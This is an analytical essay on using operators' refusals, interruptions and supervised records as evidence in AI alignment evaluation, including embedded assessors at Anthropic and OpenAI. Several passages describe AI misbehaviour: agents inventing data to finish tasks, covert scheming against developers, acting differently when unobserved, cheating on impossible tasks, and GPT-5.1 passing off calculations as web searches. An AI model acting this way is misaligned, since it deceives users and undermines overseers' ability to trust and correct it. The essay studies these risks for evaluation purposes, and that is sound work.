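The developers had mostly tested their own systems, while the objections concerned how those systems would work with the people and equipment around them. A developer's confidence in its own part of the job can therefore be justified and still be a poor guide to how the whole will perform. Epic had measured how well its model ranked patients, but nurses had to act on the alerts. The Auto GCAS tests showed that the aircraft would pull up, but pilots knew how often they flew low on purpose. Aurora had tested its driving system extensively, but Paccar, which made the truck, knew the vehicle.

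| | What the cautious side knew | What the developer could do about it | How long an answer took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic | Most alerts led to nothing | Count alerts and retrain the model for each hospital | About two and a half years from Michigan's pause to version 2, which still produced too many alerts |
| Auto GCAS | When low flying is deliberate | Delay the takeover until the last moment | Many years of development, then about a year of ordinary service |
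| Aurora | Which parts of the truck were prototypes | Very little without details from Paccar | 14 months to find a different truck, and no answer yet about the original one |

The pilots' objection was the easiest to act on because they described the failure they feared, a fly-up that came too early, and engineers could test for it. "Too many alerts" was less precise, but a hospital could count alerts and compare them with diagnoses. Paccar may have given Aurora details in private, but it publicly named no failure that a test could rule out. Aurora therefore could not show that Paccar was wrong, however many miles its trucks drove successfully.

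A vague objection can still be right. Paccar may have had a good reason that it didn't want to share with competitors, and a nurse may sense that a tool is unreliable long before anyone can measure it. But when a refusal comes without a reason, other people can't learn much from it and the developer can't fix the problem. Aurora had a strong incentive to find another supplier instead, which let it expand without finding out whether Paccar was right.

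All three systems went into use and attracted enough attention for people to study or report on them. If an operator rejects a system completely, there may be no later record to compare with the decision. These cases therefore don't show that caution is usually at least partly justified.

Records also tend to include more of caution's mistakes than its successes. Investigators can identify and count the fatal crashes that Auto GCAS would have prevented, but if a truck observer prevents a crash, there may be nothing to investigate. Suppose that 100 operators refuse a system and half of them are right. If evidence comes to light for 40% of the mistaken refusals but only 10% of the correct ones, the known cases will be 20 mistakes and 5 good decisions, and caution will appear to have been wrong 80% of the time instead of 50%.

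The bias can also run the other way. Journals want to publish findings that a popular model performs badly, while a hospital that finds the model works as advertised may not write a paper. Epic's model is famous because it did badly at Michigan, and nobody knows how many hospitals tested it, found it useful and kept using it without publishing the results.

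## Using operator behaviour in alignment evaluation

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, rather than whether it can do a task. Suppose an agent matching invoices to orders finds an invoice with no order. If it doesn't notice that the order is missing, it lacks capability, but if it notices and invents an order to finish the job, it has an alignment problem. Making the agent more capable might only make the invented order more convincing.

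Evaluators already need some evidence from use. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, lists four claims a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Laboratory tests cannot establish the third claim, which requires records of the model's work for the company's staff. Customers also produce records whenever they refuse a request, interrupt a run or take away a permission, but they do so for so many reasons that an evaluator has to work out how much evidence each record provides.

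### Reluctance as a noisy test

A refusal is like a medical test that often comes back positive for healthy people. Suppose 100 systems in 1,000 are unsafe for their task, and operators refuse 80% of the unsafe ones and 60% of the safe ones. They refuse 80 unsafe systems and 540 safe ones, so the chance that a refused system is unsafe is

80 / (80 + 540) = 13%

This is barely above the 10% we started with. If operators refused only 10% of the safe systems, they would refuse 90 of them, and the chance would be

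80 / (80 + 90) = 47%

Reducing needless refusals would help much more than improving detection. If operators refused every unsafe system but still refused 60% of the safe ones, the chance would be only 16%.

Several refusals that are each weak evidence that a system is unsafe can together be stronger evidence. If operators refuse 80% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones, an unsafe system is 1.33 times as likely as a safe one to be refused. If they refuse 80% and 10%, it is 8 times as likely. At the 80% and 60% rates, seven independent refusals are about 7.5 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, which makes them nearly as informative as one refusal at the 80% and 10% rates. But the ratios can't be multiplied this way for seven firms with the same insurer or seven programmers who kept the same default, because their decisions aren't independent.

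Recording why operators refuse can separate the useful refusals from the rest. The next table keeps the 80% and 60% refusal rates but assumes that half of the refusals of unsafe systems and one in twelve refusals of safe systems follow a failure.

| Operator's response | Unsafe systems | Safe systems | Chance the system is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses because of a failure | 40 | 45 | 47% |
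| Refuses because of cost or habit | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| Accepts | 20 | 360 | 5% |

The operators behave exactly as before, but a refusal over cost is now slight evidence that the system is safe, because it comes from an operator who had no failure to report.

Some recorded behaviour may have a ratio close to 8 even without a stated reason. Refusing a single command has a ratio of about 4.5 at the refusal rates assumed earlier for Claude Code users. The true ratio is probably lower, because real dangers are harder to spot than planted ones.

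An operator's decision to withdraw autonomy they had already granted is a better candidate. If a programmer used auto mode for three months and then went back to approving every command, the default setting can't explain the change, and checking probably took as much effort the month before. Cancelling an agent's password or reversing a week of its work is similar. An insurance renewal or a nervous new manager could also prompt an operator to withdraw autonomy, so it is still worth asking why.

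Interruptions are harder to classify. Anthropic's usage data puts interruptions because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive" in a single category. This combines annoying delays with cases where the agent did more than its user asked, which may indicate an alignment problem.

Nobody has published the refusal rates needed to compare these behaviours, but an operator could measure them by planting harmful proposals for reviewers to catch. If reviewers refused 20 of 50 planted proposals and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, the rates would be 40% and 5%, a ratio of 8.

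Even when a refusal follows a real failure, it doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. The log of the run is usually better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs, the log contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The agents may have ignored evidence they knew about, but they may also have overlooked it through ordinary incompetence. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents overlook such evidence and succeed anyway.

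Operators can also give up on an agent because of a fault in the software around it. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues searched, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### A clean record under supervision

A company may point to a year without accidents as a reason to stop reviewing an agent's work. But the record belongs to the agent and its reviewers together. If reviewers catch a share d of the harmful actions an agent attempts, only 1 − d of them do any damage. Removing the reviewers therefore multiplies the harm by

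1 / (1 − d)

Removing reviewers who catch 90% of harmful actions raises harm tenfold, while removing reviewers who catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, raises it by a factor of only about 1.16. A clean record is therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do alone if its reviewers were careful, but a much better guide if they were careless, because careless reviewers prevent little harm.

The same correction applies to the rule of three. After 30,000 supervised runs without harm, a company can put the rate of harm under supervision below 1 in 10,000. If its reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, the agent could still be attempting a harmful action once in every 1,000 runs.

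A company can improve the record by counting the harmful actions that reviewers blocked as well as those they missed. If reviewers blocked nine and missed one, the agent attempted ten. Someone has to separate those nine from the harmless actions that reviewers also refused, which is tedious, but otherwise the count reflects the reviewers' judgment as much as the agent's behaviour.

These multipliers assume that operators give the agent the same tasks as before, that the actions reviewers caught were no more harmful than those they missed, and that no other safeguard, such as an automated check, replaces the reviewers. However, people who stop supervising often hand over longer tasks. The second assumption is also doubtful, because people look more closely at deletions than at routine edits, so removing the reviewers could increase the damage by more than it increases the number of incidents.

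These estimates also assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. This can't be taken for granted, because OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. If an agent attempted five times as many harmful actions when it believed it was unwatched, the tenfold increase would become fiftyfold, and the factor of 1.16 would become about 5.8. The error could also go the other way, since an agent might propose riskier actions when it expects a person to correct them than when it knows they will run immediately.

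Reviewers block actions, but they also respond when an agent stops to ask for access or approval. Without a reviewer, the agent has to wait, give up or look for a way to proceed without permission, and records of supervised use contain few examples of which it would choose. In July, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat when faced with impossible tasks. Evaluators can therefore use records of stops and interruptions to decide which situations to test, even when those records are weak evidence about safety.

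### When a default changes

Developers usually evaluate a model before they release it, but autonomy can increase without a new model because a developer can change a default for millions of sessions at once. An alignment evaluation that assumed a person was approving each command would then be out of date.

A large gap between capability and granted autonomy is therefore a risk in itself. If operators use very little of the autonomy a system can handle, an update can add in a day what had gone unused for years, whereas a change of settings can't add much if they already use nearly all of it. A coding agent that runs 10 million sessions a month and attempts something harmful in one of every 100,000 would make 100 such attempts a month.

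| Who checks the agent's actions | Harmful actions that get through each month |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers who catch 90% | 10 |
| Reviewers who catch 13.6% | 86 |
| An automated check that catches 89% | 11 |
| Nobody | 100 |

Replacing careless reviewers with the automated check would prevent about 75 harmful actions a month. Replacing careful reviewers with it would change very little, but removing them without a replacement would add 90 harmful actions a month. Anthropic was right to build and test such a check before changing its default. A developer that dropped the prompts only because its customers rarely refused anything could make the same change with a much worse result.

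People usually answer calls for more testing by saying that gradual release produces evidence no test can. Mitchell and colleagues, who want more human oversight of agents, accept part of this reasoning. They argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing long sequences thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations. Similarly, only ordinary flying could settle the F-16 pilots' main worry, which was needless takeovers.

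Releasing autonomy in stages limits the harm if the developer has underestimated the risk. If the developer in the example first changed the default for 1% of sessions, and the agent was ten times as dangerous as expected, there would be about 10 harmful attempts in the first month instead of 1,000. The developer should choose those sessions at random, because volunteers, like auto mode's early users, may have safer projects or better backups than other users.

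Gradual release doesn't help much with a failure that is irreversible or that spreads from one agent to hundreds of others, since even a release to 1% of sessions could be enough to cause it. It also exposes people who never agreed to take part, such as the customer whose records an agent deletes. Trying a new level of autonomy on a small scale makes sense after testing it, but doesn't justify skipping the test, because the developer needs some idea of the worst likely outcome to decide whether 1% is small enough.

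### Tests built from real conversations

Developers have begun to test models on customers' conversations. OpenAI introduced "production evaluations" in December 2025 and described a fuller version the following June in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes a recent conversation, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. OpenAI uses the rate they find to predict how often the model will misbehave after release.

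OpenAI checked these predictions using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release. Across the GPT-5 models it studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 (for example, predicting 15 cases in 100,000 when the actual rate was 10), but some errors were far larger.

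The method can also find problems that nobody designed a test for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. In the December post, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI blamed a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and reported that the habit accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. Replaying conversations with the earlier GPT-5 would have revealed the habit before release. This finding was made in hindsight, but it shows that the new model's replies can reveal something new, because the old conversations contained no examples of the habit.

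Tests that replay real conversations are also much harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of conventional test sets such as SWE-bench. This avoids much of the problem of models behaving well because they recognise a test, though a model that can't tell tests from real use might also behave badly in both.

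Agent sessions are harder to replay, because a new model repeating old commands on live systems could do damage. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents running GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original files and a database of earlier tool responses. A model asked to tell the simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance.

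OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A product that handled 100 million messages a day could produce almost 500 serious failures a day without the method detecting them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper, therefore keeps conventional stress tests for rare and severe risks.

A more basic limitation for studying autonomy is that old conversations reflect how people used the product at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a more capable model or a new tool may change what people do. It also mostly simulates one reply at a time, so if a user corrected the agent in the original conversation, the new model receives a conversation that already includes the correction. Replaying supervised work can show whether a new model is better or worse than the old one under supervision, but it can't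 show what either would do if it worked all night with nobody answering its questions.

Monitoring after release can cover some of this. Anthropic's usage study concluded that overseeing agents effectively will require new ways to monitor them in use. It also described stopping to ask as a safety property that Anthropic trains Claude for, but acknowledged that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Evaluators could test this by giving an agent some tasks where it should ask and others where it should continue, and counting the mistakes on each.

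### Assessors inside the companies

Most of this evidence stays with developers, and until recently outsiders usually tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Granted autonomy also depends on both, so outsiders cannot determine it by testing only the finished model.

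Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun working with access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company laptops and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

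Anthropic called these categories narrow, but it then redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. Each has a different job.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
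| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers in training, tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on scores |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve training |

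Access at OpenAI is more limited than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

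Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme does not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed.

None of these projects is mainly about customers. OpenAI's assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may show how its staff supervise agents but not why a hospital would refuse to use one. Anthropic's project with the consultancy Accenture comes closest to covering customers, because Accenture helps businesses deploy AI and will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents this experience as an advantage. But Accenture also has a conflict of interest, because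 it earns money by deploying AI and so has a reason to find the models safe.

### A procedure for evaluators

A developer that wants to use this evidence should start by stating how much autonomy its safety claim covers. "The agent can fix bugs in this project without going outside it, with a person approving anything that reaches customers" is specific enough for an outsider to disprove if it were false, whereas "the agent is safe" is too vague to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising embedded assessments around the developer's claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify.

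Feng and colleagues' five levels provide a vocabulary for such claims. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose checking them by inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for the agent's potential impact and the oversight the agent receives. This takes fewer resources than watching the agent work, and nobody has to run the agent. But code can only show that an approval step exists, so evaluators would still have to find out whether anyone reads the approval requests.

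The developer should then test the agent at the level of autonomy it expects operators to grant next. Experienced users are a good source for that forecast, because ordinary users may grant next year the autonomy that experienced users grant today. When a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with every check switched off, that level already needed testing, whatever the default was. For the bug-fixing agent, an evaluator could copy the project, remove the approval step and leave the agent to work overnight. Some tasks should be impossible to complete or need a password the agent doesn't have, because it used to ask for help in those cases. The claim should expire when the developer changes the default, adds a tool or replaces the model.

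Once an agent is deployed, the product should record why users refuse its requests or interrupt it. Asking every time would add another prompt for people to click through, but asking about one refusal in ten would mean only three questions for a programmer who refuses 3% of 1,000 requests. A short list of reasons with space for a comment would probably be enough. People don't always know why they said no, so evaluators could compare a sample of the answers with the logs.

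The answers then need sorting into reasons that concern failure and reasons that concern cost or habit.

| What the operator reports | How an evaluator can use it |
| --- | --- |
| "It emailed a customer I hadn't told it to contact." | Test whether it does this again when nobody approves its messages |
| "It got the tax wrong." | Measure its success rate, and check whether it hid the mistake |
| "It kept asking me things." | Test whether it asks at the right moments |
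| "Checking it takes longer than doing the job." | Leave it out of the safety estimate |
| "I've always done this myself." | Leave it out of the safety estimate |
| "Our security team blocked it." | Ask the security team why |

A single credible report of the first kind is worth testing even if a thousand other operators are content. An evaluator who only counted refusals would not distinguish it from complaints about cost.

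### Privacy, selection and commercial interest

Recording why people stop or refuse to use an agent means collecting more information about them at work. A doctor who explains why she stopped an agent may mention a patient, and an employer could use a log of refusals to find staff who resist automation. Stronger privacy protections make findings harder to verify. In the usage study, Anthropic's researchers relied on Claude's classifications because privacy rules kept them from reading customers' sessions. A fixed list of reasons reveals less about people than a written comment, but it would not have distinguished an agent that was too slow from one that did too much.

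The people whose data developers can use may differ from everyone else. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. If half of users allow this, and a certain kind of misbehaviour is three times as common in the other half's conversations, the true rate is twice the estimate. Checking the estimate after release wouldn't reveal the error, because the later data would leave out the same people. The data also omits operators who never adopted an agent, some of whom may have the best reasons for caution.

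Outsiders who lack private data can partly substitute public data. OpenAI argues that governments and independent researchers need realistic tests too, and it tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to detect a large change in a chatbot's behaviour. Public data doesn't help much with agents, because their records contain companies' files and passwords, which makes them much harder to publish.

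Developers also have a financial interest in how people interpret operators' refusals. A company that sells agents gains if it attributes a complaint to habit rather than to a failure of the agent, because it can then respond with marketing instead of a delay. It may not do this deliberately, since someone who already believes the agent is safe will find habit the more plausible explanation. One remedy is for outside assessors to classify a sample of operators' reasons without seeing the developer's labels, and publish how often they disagree with the developer.

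That remedy depends on assessors who are free to disagree with the companies they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, but an assessor that wants to return for a longer project next year still needs an invitation from OpenAI.
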